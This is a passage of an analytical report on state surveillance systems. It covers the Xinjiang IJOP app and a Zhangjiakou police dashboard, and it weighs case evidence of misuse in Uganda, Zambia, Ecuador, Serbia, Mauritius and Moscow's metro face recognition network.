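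Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it, or work out what it does from its code and data. Cure53 rebuilt many of the app's screens from the code. Where a page would not display, the researchers read its code directly. They showed the screenshots to a person who knew the app, and he recognised it. They had no password, so they never logged in, and they did not connect to the police servers. The result was in effect a large set of blank forms, which show the fields and the answers officials could choose but contain no real person's record. The central system that decides whom to flag remained "largely a black box", in Human Rights Watch's words.

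An official who opened the data form first chose the setting from a menu: a home visit, the street, a political education camp, the registration of someone who had travelled abroad, or contact with a Xinjiang resident living elsewhere in China. The form then had fields for details such as the person's height, blood type and political affiliation. Other pages covered religion, activities abroad, car colour, bank account and relatives, as well as accounts on any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, mostly foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp. In some settings the official also had to say whether the person belonged to one of 36 types that the police watched especially closely. The platform linked all of this to the person's national identity number.

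In Xinjiang, officials typed in much of the data by hand, unlike in the New York example, where a car's movements were recorded without any effort by the police. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit homes regularly, and some of them enter what they learn into the app. The app also scores officials on the tasks they complete.

### What raised a flag

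The central system sends orders called "investigative missions" to officers' phones through the app. Each type of mission has its own alert and follow-up form, so the list of types shows what the police considered suspicious.

| Trigger | What the alert told the officer | What the officer had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | Dates and meter reading | The reason, such as new appliances, renovation, farming or "no explanation" |
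| Someone other than the registered owner buys petrol for a car | Time and frequency of petrol station visits | Why driver and owner differ |
| A car drops out of the records | Where the system last recorded it | Whether the owner had lent, sold or stopped using it, or driven it out of Xinjiang |
| A stay abroad "for too long" | Country, reason for leaving, last recorded movement | Contacts abroad, and what was on the person's phone |
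| A relative takes out a new phone number | Personal details and the "problem" | Why, plus bank account, vehicle, internet tools and family |

The officer then had to say on every form whether the person seemed suspicious or needed further investigation. None of these behaviours is a crime. Human Rights Watch found no Chinese law that limits how long a citizen may stay abroad or makes it an offence to use WhatsApp. Some triggers concerned religion, such as giving money to a mosque or preaching the Quran without permission, but most would apply equally to anyone in the region. The group concluded that the platform collects data on the whole population and that finding terrorists is not its central goal.

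The technology behind the flags looks simple. The app mostly points to conditional rules, such as sending an officer if the person at the petrol pump is not the car's registered owner. Such a rule can work without prediction, using only two databases that share an identity number. It also flags anyone who refuels a borrowed car. CETC, the state-owned military contractor whose subsidiaries supplied the platform and wrote the app, announced in 2016 that it would build a "big data" program to predict terrorism. The central system may use more advanced methods that left no trace in the app, so the app's code alone is not enough to judge how sophisticated the platform is.

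The menus also suggest gaps in the integration. When an identity card went unused for some time, the officer could report that its holder had left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch reasons that a platform connected to its counterparts in other provinces would have known this already. The same menu includes "subjected to criminal detention" and "subjected to political education", so by the same reasoning the platform did not reliably receive the authorities' own lists of detainees. The entries are also evidence about the camps, because the menu lists detention alongside hospital stays and tours as an ordinary reason for a card to go unused.

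### What followed a flag

At checkpoints, the platform flagged people by identity card, face or phone. Some gates collected phone identifiers without the owners' knowledge. The software code for these alerts suggests that officers could receive three instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

Former residents described how this affected them and their families. After several weeks in police detention, a man the interviewers call Alim could go where he liked for a week. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police took him to the station, told him to avoid public places and explained that they updated the list every day. One woman's husband was detained after officers found WhatsApp on his phone, although she had sent a receipt showing that the phone came with it installed. An official phoned another woman and disputed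 how long she had had her number. She then used her son's identity card to buy a new SIM card and called her daughter abroad with it, and the authorities detained her and her son.

These accounts closely match the app's triggers. Human Rights Watch recorded them for a September 2018 report, before Cure53 began its work, so the witnesses cannot have fitted their stories to the app's menus. But the witnesses could not see the system, so none of them can say which rule picked them out, or whether an informer or a suspicious official did so instead. The app also does not show what share of its missions ended in detention.

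Human Rights Watch wrote to the heads of CETC and of the subsidiary that developed the app and received no answer. The app also contained code from Face++, a product of the Chinese face recognition company Megvii. Megvii first told the group that it had no relationship with the IJOP, and later that its access logs showed nobody had ever actively used the account in the code. Human Rights Watch checked, found that the code could not run, and corrected its report. A police app can therefore contain code for a function that never worked, which is a reason for some caution about every screen that the researchers rebuilt but never saw in use.

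### The Zhangjiakou dashboard

Unlike the first find, the second contained real people's records, but it may never have gone into service. The Sydney Morning Herald's *The mysterious database that provides clues to China's foreign surveillance* describes how Marc Hofer, a German journalist and security researcher who publishes as NetAskari, found it in January 2026. He was looking through websites connected to China's Ministry of Public Security when he reached a log-in page with the police emblem and the heading "Dynamic Control Platform for Overseas Personnel". The username and password were already filled in, according to NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes*, an account of a New York Times investigation, so anybody who found the page could have opened the files. By May the site had gone.

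The platform was meant for the police of Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing that hosted part of the 2022 Winter Olympics. NetAskari's *Sharp Eyes* describes it as a test system with no live data feed, in which some functions were only hinted at or simulated. Every person in it had the same "risk level" of 63%, evidently a placeholder. But many of the records were real. They included about 350 foreign journalists who had been based in Beijing around 2021, Hofer among them, with passport numbers, private phone numbers and the photographs that officials take when journalists renew their visas. NetAskari's *Tracking China's mass surveillance capabilities via abandoned online dashboards* describes a dashboard Hofer had found earlier, a "provincial-level holographic archive system" filled with randomly generated people, which could have been anyone's design exercise. The visa photographs are much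 harder to explain that way, and Hofer concludes that whoever set up the Zhangjiakou system had access to government data.

NDTV puts the total at nearly 12,000 entries, with more than 700 foreigners living in the city. The platform placed citizens of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in a "Five Eyes" group, named after those countries' intelligence alliance. It classed Egypt, Iran, Israel, Morocco, Pakistan and Sudan as "key countries". It also had separate folders for people from Hong Kong and Taiwan, foreign students, foreign spouses and "key persons", the police term for activists, fugitives and others they regard as a risk to order.

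### Inside a "holographic profile"

Chinese police and their suppliers use "holographic" for a file that shows a person from every side. The broadcaster Deutsche Welle applied the term to the Zhangjiakou records in an article by Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*. The fullest files combined:

- identity and visa details, address, employer or course of study, marital status and sometimes religion;
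- train journeys down to the carriage and seat, flights, and hotel stays;
- sightings by face recognition cameras, including the times at which students entered their campus;
- hospital visits, petrol purchases and places the person often went;
- photographs from the face recognition gates of a ski resort.

The ski gates are the most revealing source because they show a private company's system being repurposed. A resort installs such gates to stop people sharing passes, but the dashboard listed the resort's Chinese and foreign visitors with their names and passport details. It showed one American journalist in ski clothing.

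NetAskari suspects that the profile is a standard template for all citizens, which the developers adapted for foreigners. According to Zheng, the system noted whether someone often visited "petition areas", where Chinese people bring complaints about local officials to higher authorities. Few foreign skiers do that, which supports NetAskari's suspicion. The petrol field puzzled Hofer, who guessed that the police fear protesters setting themselves on fire. The Xinjiang app suggests a more ordinary possibility, that fuel purchases link a driver to a car.

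The platform also drew graphs of who knows whom, based on how often people appeared together. A graph built only from cameras would link two colleagues who meet every day, but it would also link two strangers who take the same train to work. It is unknown whether the designers had a way to tell these pairs apart.

The evidence of actual use is mixed. A log of recent log-ins listed several police stations in Zhangjiakou and beyond, which suggests that officers had at least tried the system. But the software became unstable over the months Hofer watched it, as if nobody maintained it any longer, and the Times could not establish whether the police used it. Zheng claims more than this evidence supports. The article describes warnings that reach the police the moment a journalist enters their area, and itineraries that officers can predict from mobile payments. The system may have been designed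 to do this, but a demonstration without a live feed cannot show that these features work.

The camera records are stronger evidence than the software around them. Sophia Yan, formerly the Telegraph's correspondent in China, found 78 sightings of herself at a single road junction, and records from supermarkets and underground stations. Political Wire's *How China Keeps Tabs On Foreigners* (2026) quotes the Times on sightings at markets, shopping malls and a mosque. If these entries are as genuine as the passport numbers beside them, some working camera system had already recognised foreigners by face, repeatedly and in different places, before anyone loaded the results into a demonstration. Comparing the 78 sightings with Yan's own diary would show roughly how many were correct.

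### Patents, sales material and replies

The Times used public tender documents to link the dashboard to Origin Dynamic, a Beijing company that sells robots and surveillance equipment to police and is partly owned by local government officials in the city of Yancheng. The company applied for a patent on a system with an almost identical design in 2023. Neither the company nor the Zhangjiakou police answered the newspaper's requests for comment, according to the Japanese firm Timewell, which traced how the story spread.

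Other suppliers have described similar products. The television maker Hisense filed a patent in 2019 for building "holographic" files on key persons, using software that extracts their relationships and draws conclusions from them. Purchases are better evidence of demand than patents, which show only that a company had thought of a method. Zheng reports that police in Shanghai's Putuo district awarded a contract worth about $200,000 for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System" in 2025. That is about a hundredth of what Tajikistan borrowed for its safe city, so the contract probably paid for software that would draw on the police's existing cameras and databases.

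Sales material can also reveal categories that no contract mentions. *Tiandy PRC China Surveillance Giant*, by the American video surveillance industry publication IPVM, found that the camera maker Tiandy offered Uyghur tracking, "minority estimation" and software to manage "tiger chairs", in which police restrain detainees during interrogation. Intel, whose partnership with Tiandy covered video recorders, told IPVM that it would look into the matter. Because these were Tiandy's own products, there is little doubt that it meant police to use them for these purposes. Sales material is poor evidence, however, of how well software can guess a person's ethnicity from a face.

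Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) described a "Police Cloud" outside Xinjiang, designed to track and predict the activities of dissidents, activists and ethnic minorities. The New York Times' *'An Invisible Cage'* (2022) covered police systems intended to predict crimes and protests. The aims are consistent across regions and companies, so the Xinjiang menus are unlikely to have been peculiar to one supplier.

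Results are much harder to find. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), an analysis of some 76,000 Chinese procurement notices and related documents, judged coordination between systems to be "partial at best" and their effectiveness uncertain. Mozur and Krolik's *A Surveillance Net Blankets China’s Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (2019) provides one of the few measurements, taken from the database of a system at a single housing complex in Zhengzhou. The system had logged about 67,000 phones and 8,700 faces and had paired about 3,000 phones with a face. Fewer than one phone in twenty was paired, presumably because scanners also pick up phones whose owners never face a camera. If the pairs were correct, the system could have linked about a third of the faces to a name and a phone that could be tracked, but the counts do not show whether they were.

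### How far this carries over to exported systems

None of the documents above shows what a police force in Africa or Latin America received. A direct transfer is unlikely for two reasons. The Xinjiang platform depends on conditions that few buyers can reproduce, such as one identity number that petrol stations, phone companies and checkpoints all record, and many officials who visit homes. Systems also differ within China. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, notes that even Chinese cities and provinces bought from different firms, that their systems do not always work together, and that police software often fails to connect with other services in the same city. A ministry abroad that buys cameras and a command centre gets the framework but must supply the databases itself.

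CETC's subsidiaries and Origin Dynamic built the two systems that researchers have been able to examine, while Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision dominate the export counts. CETC is also Hikvision's controlling shareholder, but that does not mean their systems use the same code.

Leaked internal files from a supplier can show which customer had which version of a system and what went wrong with it. DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 1* analyses such files from a supplier of internet censorship systems, including project tickets, bug reports and deployment records. They show systems in Xinjiang and other Chinese provinces and exports to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. For camera platforms, the nearest substitute is to study individual buyers and what their police did with the equipment.

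## Case studies of exported systems in Uganda, Zambia, Ecuador and Serbia

Uganda, Zambia, Ecuador and Serbia all bought surveillance systems from Chinese companies, and journalists or campaigners have looked into how each government used them. Accounts of these cases often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that police could use a platform against the opposition, which a contract or a list of functions is enough to show. The second is that they did so, which requires evidence linking the platform to a real operation, such as an official's admission, an internal document or a witness. The third is that the platform let police do what they otherwise could not have done. This is the hardest to show because it depends on what police could have done with informers, ordinary cameras and phone records.

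### Uganda's cameras and the protests of 2020

President Yoweri Museveni ordered a national camera network after gunmen killed a senior police officer, Andrew Felix Kaweesi, in 2017. *Surveillance State*, a study by the Ugandan digital rights group Unwanted Witness, reports that the first phase put 3,233 cameras in the 18 police divisions of greater Kampala. Later phases were to cover other towns, highways and border crossings. Huawei supplied the system for $126 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*. The police said it would cut violent crime.

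The police run the network from their headquarters in the Naguru district of Kampala. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* reports 83 monitoring centres, 522 operators and 50 commanders in the capital. If the operators work in three equal shifts, each one on duty has about 19 cameras to watch, so the police must get most of their results from recorded footage or software alerts. At the launch, the police chief told Museveni he planned to connect the cameras to other agencies' data.

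Opposition politicians expected to be the targets. In August 2019 Ingrid Turinawe of the Forum for Democratic Change, then the largest opposition party, called the project "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us", according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). At that point, her claim was a prediction about what the police might do.

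Fifteen months later, during the election campaign, police arrested the presidential candidate Robert Kyagulanyi, a singer known as Bobi Wine. Protests and riots followed on 18 and 19 November 2020, and more than 70 people died. The police then arrested more than 836 suspects and confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped to find some of them, according to a report by the news site Quartz Africa listed in the AI Incident Database. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2023) recorded that the police had confirmed using face recognition and number plate recognition as well as CCTV to track down alleged protesters.

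Other outlets dropped the word "some" when they repeated the story. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* says the police used the cameras to track down all 836. *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters*, an article from the Kampala newspaper The Observer carried by ugdailyeye (2020), reports that more than 1,000 people were arrested after face recognition tracked them. The police admission supports neither version, because it doesn't specify whether the cameras led to ten arrests or several hundred. The police also had a motive to exaggerate, since people who believe that cameras can find anyone may stay away from protests.

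Any police force would check its cameras after a deadly riot, so using the footage is not in itself an abuse. Whether this was misuse depends on what else the police were doing. Human Rights Watch documented arbitrary arrests and unlawful detention of people accused of joining the protests, and Quartz Africa noted that no judge oversaw the use of the system. Together with the police's own statement, these reports are good evidence that a system bought to fight crime helped the police crack down on the opposition, but they do not show that the police needed it to do so. To judge that, researchers would need the arrest files, including how officers identified each person.

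In reply, a Huawei official who asked not to be named told The Observer that the company's work stopped at installing the technology. That may be true of the street cameras, and it places responsibility for the arrests on the police. But by then Huawei had known for over a year, from opposition leaders' public statements, what they feared the police would do.

The government has since added other ways to track people. In 2023 it began a scheme with a Russian contractor to fit a tracking device to every vehicle's number plate. Ugandans must also register their SIM cards with biometric data linked to their national identity record, according to Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda’s expanding digital surveillance*. Such links make it much easier for police to identify someone from a face or a phone number.

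### Intercepted messages in Uganda and Zambia

The best-known allegation against Huawei in Africa concerns encrypted messages rather than street cameras. The Wall Street Journal published it in August 2019, and Kaieteur News (2019), a Guyanese newspaper, reprinted the article. According to senior security officials, six officers of a Ugandan cyber-surveillance unit had orders in 2018 to get into Bobi Wine's encrypted communications. After trying for days with spyware and failing, they turned to Huawei technicians who worked in their offices, and the technicians got them in within two days. The target was a WhatsApp group, according to SiliconANGLE's *Huawei employees allegedly helped African governments spy on opponents* (2019). Afterwards, police broke up a concert where Wine had planned to present surprise opposition guests.

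The Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks* puts Zambia's spending on safe city technology at over $250 million. Huawei's rival ZTE won the main contract. The Journal alleged that Huawei experts helped the authorities get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers critical of President Edgar Lungu and locate the bloggers through phone data. Police then arrested them. No part of that operation required a camera, so it is not evidence of what Zambia's safe city does.

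The Ugandan and Zambian governments denied the report within days, according to *Uganda, Zambia deny Huawei helped spy on political opponents* (2019), an AFP dispatch published by BSS. Huawei rejected the allegations completely and said it had "never been engaged in 'hacking' activities", in a statement quoted in Nexa's *Huawei Technicians Helped African Governments Spy on Political Opponents* (2019).

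A statement from Zambia's ruling party, the Patriotic Front, is evidence against the denials. In April 2019, four months before the Journal's report, the party wrote on its Facebook page that police working with Chinese experts at Huawei had "managed to track" four bloggers and arrest them (The China Project, *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents*, 2019). The party may have been boasting, and Huawei's name would make a threat to other bloggers more frightening, but the party had no obvious reason to invent Huawei's part. For Uganda, the Journal's evidence came from officials who had worked directly with the technicians and from police documents that named them. Huawei employees therefore probably gave this kind of help in both countries.

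The evidence against the company as a whole is much weaker. The Journal did not find that executives in China knew what the technicians were doing, or that anyone was spying for Beijing. Critics who cite the two cases as proof of a Chinese state operation go beyond its findings.

The Ugandan interception is nevertheless the best evidence in any of these countries that a supplier enabled something police could not do alone, because the officers had tried and failed before the technicians helped. The unit already had the spyware but needed the technicians' skill to use it successfully. When governments buy a platform on a turnkey contract, the supplier's engineers come into police offices for training and maintenance, and officers can ask them for favours outside the contract. In such cases, the engineers may matter more than the cameras.

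### Ecuador's emergency system and its intelligence service

Ecuador's ECU-911 began as an emergency call service. President Rafael Correa's government started installing it in 2011, using technology from CEIEC and Huawei. The Verge's *Ecuador’s intelligence agency caught monitoring public video feeds* reports up to 4,200 cameras, 16 monitoring centres and about 3,000 staff. Ecuadorian officials led the design and adapted the Chinese equipment to local needs, so the system was not simply a copy of one in China.

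Ecuador bought the system after a financial crisis in which it defaulted on foreign bonds in 2008 and came to rely on Chinese credit. Autonomia Digital's *The Impact of China’s Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) concludes that the country became dependent on China for technology, finance and operations. A favourable account of the system, *Chinese technology improves Ecuador’s emergency reaction capability*, also contains evidence of operational dependence. It reports that CEIEC employees reached the command centre in Quito ten minutes after a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck the coast in April 2016, and restored communications within half an hour. Their response probably saved lives, but it also shows that Ecuador still relied on the supplier's staff in an emergency five years after installation began.

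Mozur, Kessel and Chan (2019), in *Made in China, Exported to the World*, a New York Times investigation, found that Ecuador's surveillance cameras sent footage to the domestic intelligence agency, Senain, as well as to the police. The official account was that the footage went to the police, who reviewed it by hand. The discovery was partly luck. During an interview in an unmarked agency bunker, a reporter turned what he thought was a dimmer switch, and a frosted window cleared to show agents watching the police feeds.

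The reporters saw the screens themselves, so the evidence of access is unusually direct. But an intelligence agency can have lawful reasons to look at street cameras, such as following drug traffickers. An innocent explanation is less convincing here because the agency had a long record under Correa of following, intimidating and attacking political opponents, and because the government had left the agency out of its description of the system.

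Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, said in April 2019 that the previous government had perversely used ECU-911 for espionage, according to Global Voices' *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador* (2022). Moreno had been Correa's vice-president but was by then his bitter enemy, so he gained from the accusation, and it carries less weight than a president's statement about his own state's system normally would. He had also been in office for almost two years when the Times described the agency's access as current, so if that access was an abuse, it did not end with Correa. Huawei told the newspaper that it plays no part in setting public policy on how customers use its technology, and its unnamed official said much the same in Uganda a year later.

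There is little reason to think ECU-911 gave the agency a new ability. Agents could already follow opponents on foot, though cameras make this cheaper and harder to notice. According to TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019), the system had too few cameras and staff to work well even against crime. Venezuela, Bolivia and Angola nevertheless bought versions of it. Better software could change this assessment, but the state has been secretive about whether it uses face recognition and who supplies it.

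### Serbia's cameras without a law

Serbia's Interior Ministry bought cameras from Huawei and began installing them in Belgrade without first securing legal approval for face recognition. *A Disturbing Marriage*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, describes how researchers filed freedom of information requests and pieced the plan together, largely from Huawei's website. The pages disappeared when the researchers told the public. The authorities admitted that the cameras could recognise faces but have repeatedly denied that the function is switched on.

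The cameras may have affected protest anyway. The South China Morning Post reported in *Huawei's facial recognition technology causes anxiety in Serbia* that hundreds of them had appeared by 2019 and that some people had second thoughts about joining demonstrations against the government. Officials said the cameras reduced crime. Rodoljub Šabić, a former data protection commissioner, warned that the system "can be used to trail political opponents", as ANSA (2019) reported. Like Turinawe in Uganda, he was warning about what the police could do.

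Serbian law requires a data protection impact assessment before such a project. The ministry must explain why it needs the data, the risks to the people recorded and the safeguards it will use. It must also show that the system is necessary, meaning that a less intrusive method would not do, and proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the intrusion. Three Serbian organisations examined the ministry's assessment and found that it failed both the formal and the substantive requirements. The data protection commissioner agreed, according to Statewatch's *Serbia*. The ministry rewrote the assessment twice, and the commissioner found both versions inadequate. In May 2022 the ministry produced another draft, and SHARE Foundation, a Belgrade digital rights group that had examined the first, again objected that the ministry had not shown necessity or proportionality.

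The ministry also tried to obtain a legal basis after the purchase. A police bill in 2021 would have permitted biometric surveillance, but the interior minister withdrew it after protests. A second bill went the same way at the end of 2022, following two public hearings, as EDRi's *SERBIA* (2023) recounts. According to SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws*, the proposals allowed two forms of search:

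- An automated search would look for faces in real time, at chosen locations or for chosen people.
- A "semi-automated" search would go back through recordings, either to identify an unknown face or to trace where a known person had been.

Searching recordings is more far-reaching in one respect, because the system must keep usable images of everyone who passed.

Meanwhile, police were using cameras against protesters. RFE/RL (2022), the American-funded broadcaster, saw dozens of fines sent by post that cited video footage as the means of identification. Some recipients said that no officer had checked their identity at the protest. The commissioner's inspectors found that the ministry had not used face recognition during the protests, and RFE/RL's investigation found no instance of its use anywhere in Serbia. Officers can identify people in footage without it, by recognising activists they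 already know or by comparing the footage with photographs on social media.

Serbian police are therefore documented as having used video to punish protesters, but not as having used a Chinese platform's face recognition to do so. Ordinary cameras would have worked just as well. The ministry's denials still leave doubt about later years, because it had bought Griffeye, a Swedish forensic program that can search for faces in recorded material. The ministry could truthfully say that its street cameras do not recognise faces and still be able to search their footage with other software.

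Surveillance equipment continued to spread after the bills were withdrawn. Vreme's *BIRN*, which covers an investigation from December 2025, describes public bodies that had bought face recognition cameras over the previous three years. In the city of Novi Sad, cameras on 200 buses send their recordings to central software that can recognise faces and store up to a million profiles. Experts told the reporters that Serbian law does not allow this. Privacy International's *Serbia’s Expanding Surveillance Network Raises Privacy and Legal Concerns* reports that public institutions have also bought number plate readers, voice recognition and drones, and that many have put such devices in schools and hospitals. Public debate centred on the police and Huawei, while a bus company could build a similar system with much less attention.

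In spring 2026 the Interior Ministry had a new bill on its handling of data, part of a package that the government planned to adopt by the end of June. BCBP (2026), a Belgrade security policy centre that had also examined the original assessment, objected that the bill left important terms undefined, including the "passivisation" of data, a kind of restricted processing that appears in neither Serbian nor European data protection law. The centre also wanted the bill to set out each safeguard in detail. The Geopost's *Serbia akuzohet për përdorim të softuerëve për gjurmimin e qytetarëve* reports that an earlier draft police law had dropped all mention of biometrics after the public outcry, and that Serbia uses Russian and Japanese tracking software. Leaving biometrics out of a law neither permits nor limits their use.

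The clearest recent evidence of spying on opponents of the Serbian government again involves phones. SHARE Foundation has confirmed that advanced spyware targeted at least 14 people in 2026, including student activists and a member of parliament. A phone holds messages, contacts and location history, so it reveals far more about what a particular opponent is planning than a street camera does. Cameras are more useful to police for identifying unknown people in a crowd.

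### Mauritius and the problem of case selection

These four countries are well known because reporters found problems there, so they can't be used to estimate how often governments misuse such systems. The 2026 report from the Institute of Development Studies is a better starting point because it covers 11 African buyers and is not limited to places with a known scandal. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* summarises the report's main finding on use, which is that governments often use the systems against political opponents, journalists and peaceful protesters. Almost none of the 11 countries has a dedicated law on public cameras, face recognition or AI.

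Its co-editor Wakabi told CIVICUS that governments were "consistently" using the infrastructure to monitor dissent across the countries studied. His specific examples cover fewer countries. In Uganda and Zimbabwe, he said, the authorities use face recognition and other tools to identify critics, sometimes after a protest has ended. In Mozambique, they have reportedly put cameras in areas where the opposition is strong. Crime and traffic could also explain where those cameras are, because opposition areas are often cities, which have more of both. Telling the motives apart would require comparing camera numbers with crime rates in government and opposition areas.

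Wakabi also cites Senegal and Zambia, which spent heavily although they face little terrorism. Counter-terrorism is therefore a poor justification there, but this does not prove a political motive. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) attributes purchases to price, availability and hopes of solving local security problems, which would apply equally to honest and repressive buyers.

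Mauritius is a useful contrast because it has a large Huawei system, but Wakabi named no political use of it. Huawei signed the contract in December 2017. According to AidData, the Chinese loan for part of the cost carries 2% interest over 20 years, with a seven-year grace period. The package included a camera network, police radio, emergency response and a command system. Shinn (2023) puts the number of cameras at 4,000 for an island of about 1.3 million people. Kampala received about 800 fewer in its first phase.

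Kasenally (2022), in *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius?*, reports that the government approved the camera project through an opaque and irregular process, and that police arbitrarily arrested journalists and other citizens in the same years. Her concern about the cameras, however, is how the state may eventually use the data. Police can harass critics without a platform, so repression in a country that has one does not prove that the platform contributed.

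The absence of a scandal in Mauritius could mean that the police have kept to crime and traffic, or that nobody outside has been able to check. Much of what is known about abuses elsewhere came from an official's boast or a reporter's accident with a light switch, which suggests that other abuses have gone unnoticed. Mauritius has opposition politicians, courts and journalists who could expose abuse, so the lack of a scandal there is somewhat more reassuring than in Algeria or Rwanda. It is still weak evidence that the police have not misused the system. The potential for misuse is clear, but no misuse has been documented.

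Choosing cases by supplier also distorts the picture. In *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* (2026), Jili, who has long studied Chinese surveillance exports to Africa, argues against treating them as an exceptional threat. He writes that governments draw on a worldwide market in intrusive tools and want to combine products from several countries. The cases here support his argument. Uganda added a Russian plate-tracking scheme to its Chinese cameras, Zambia sought Korean finance, and Serbia bought Swedish software. An investigator who looks only for Huawei will miss the other suppliers and may blame the seller for the buyer's choices. A fairer estimate would come from a random sample of buyers of Chinese, American and other systems, each examined with equal effort whether or not anyone had complained.

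## Case studies of home-built systems in Moscow, Hong Kong and East Jerusalem

Moscow, Hong Kong and the Israeli authorities in East Jerusalem and the West Bank city of Hebron all run face recognition networks that they did not buy as Chinese export packages. The Russian and Israeli cases help to test whether political misuse of a system depends more on its supplier or its operator. If Chinese supply were the main cause, police with Russian or Israeli software should use it against opponents less than the police in Uganda did. Hong Kong is part of China, so it cannot be used to test the supplier's role, but its police have published storage limits and approval rules, so it helps show how well such rules work.

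### Moscow's cameras

Moscow's city government announced one of the world's largest face recognition networks in 2017. The network had 160,000 cameras at the time, but just over 3,000 fed the recognition software, according to Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*. Later figures conflict. All of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had live face recognition by September 2020, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). The EU asylum agency's *Surveillance of the population* cites an official Russian figure from 2024 of about 230,000 cameras, only a third of them connected to face recognition. Perhaps the city can connect any camera to the software but analyses only some of the video.

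The algorithms come from one Belarusian and three Russian companies. Reuters found that at least three of the four had used chips from the American firms Nvidia or Intel, and that the companies had entered a US government face recognition test. One also won $40,000 in a prize contest run by an American intelligence agency. Nvidia and Intel said they had stopped all shipments to Russia in March 2022.

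The metro photographs passengers at its gates and compares each face with a database. Officials call the system Sfera, Russian for "sphere".

### Detaining protesters before they protest

Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases and concluded that surveillance cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them after demonstrations in 2021. The files document the use of camera footage more clearly than the use of face recognition. In most of the cases that relied on surveillance, police used footage from the city's information technology department, according to Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*. Several files mention a recognition algorithm, and some describe police comparing passport photographs with street images.

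OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political repression, believes that police prefer not to record their use of face recognition. In 2018 it counted 219 detentions made after protests rather than during them. In 2021 it counted at least 454, including 363 after a single rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The increase does not prove that face recognition was responsible, and OVD-Info attributes it partly to closer monitoring of social networks.

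After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police began to detain people who had not yet protested. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* records at least 141 such cases, 80 of them on two public holidays, Victory Day and Russia Day. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one had understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. One was taking her mother to a doctor, and another was going to the theatre with his family. Police held the 29 for between ten minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them, but at least 12 had to sign a promise not to protest or an acknowledgement of a warning before they could leave.

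Court decisions quoted in OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) confirm these accounts from the police side. In one case, two officers testified that in August 2022 a Sfera operator had texted to tell them a woman listed for taking part in a rally had entered Novoperedelkino station. In another, an officer received a signal about a passenger at 19:44, and police detained the passenger on the platform two minutes later.

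This evidence is stronger than the Ugandan police's general statement that cameras had helped find some suspects, because it links a particular alert to a particular detention and, in the first case, shows why the person was on the list. It also comes close to showing that the platform gave police a new ability. Officers could hardly have picked a little-known activist out of the metro's crowds within minutes, on a day when that person had done nothing.

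By August 2023 OVD-Info knew of at least 595 uses of face recognition against dissenters. Official figures for ordinary policing are far larger. In August 2026 Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said that Sfera operated in 60 Russian regions and had led to the detention of more than 30,000 people on the federal wanted list in a year, according to *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц* on the state broadcaster's site, Vesti.ru. Sobyanin was leading the ruling party's election list at the time, and the report gives no breakdown by offence. Still, political detentions are probably a small part of what the system does, and using it against dissenters required only adding another category to the watch list.

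Other groups have reportedly been targeted too. The head of a Russian rights group told The Moscow Times (2025) that enlistment offices flag men who challenge their conscription in court as draft dodgers, and that police had detained a 19-year-old client in the metro as a result. This is one lawyer's side of a dispute, but it fits the way Sfera handles protesters. The evidence on migrants is weaker. Argumenty Nedeli's *Благодаря электронной системе распознавания лиц в московском метро* (2026) attributes the detention of about 140 people at a metro station in August to face recognition. The interior ministry's statement, quoted in Burkova's *В Москве провели рейд у одной из станций метро* (2026), says only that the migrants were on a register of "controlled persons".

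### Glukhin v. Russia

The leading court case concerns Nikolay Glukhin, who rode the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard cut-out of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced prison for protesting. The police anti-extremism unit found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel, identified Glukhin in less than two days and collected footage from the stations he had passed through. Police arrested him in the metro a week after the journey. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283. Lone protesters in Russia do not normally have to notify the authorities, but the court held that the cut-out was a "quickly (de)assembled object", which does require notice.

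Glukhin had trouble proving that the police had used face recognition. He said officers had told him so, but no police document mentioned it, and Russian law did not require the police to record its use. The European Court of Human Rights accepted his claim on indirect evidence. The police had identified him quickly from pictures that did not name him and never explained how. The Russian government did not deny using the technology and defended the arrest by citing a decree that requires metro cameras to detect "target persons". If governments could defeat such claims by keeping no records, almost nobody could bring one.

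The government also told the Court that Glukhin was not on any list of wanted persons. If this was true and the live cameras did find him, they must have used some other list. The later Sfera files, in which police list people for attending rallies, make that plausible.

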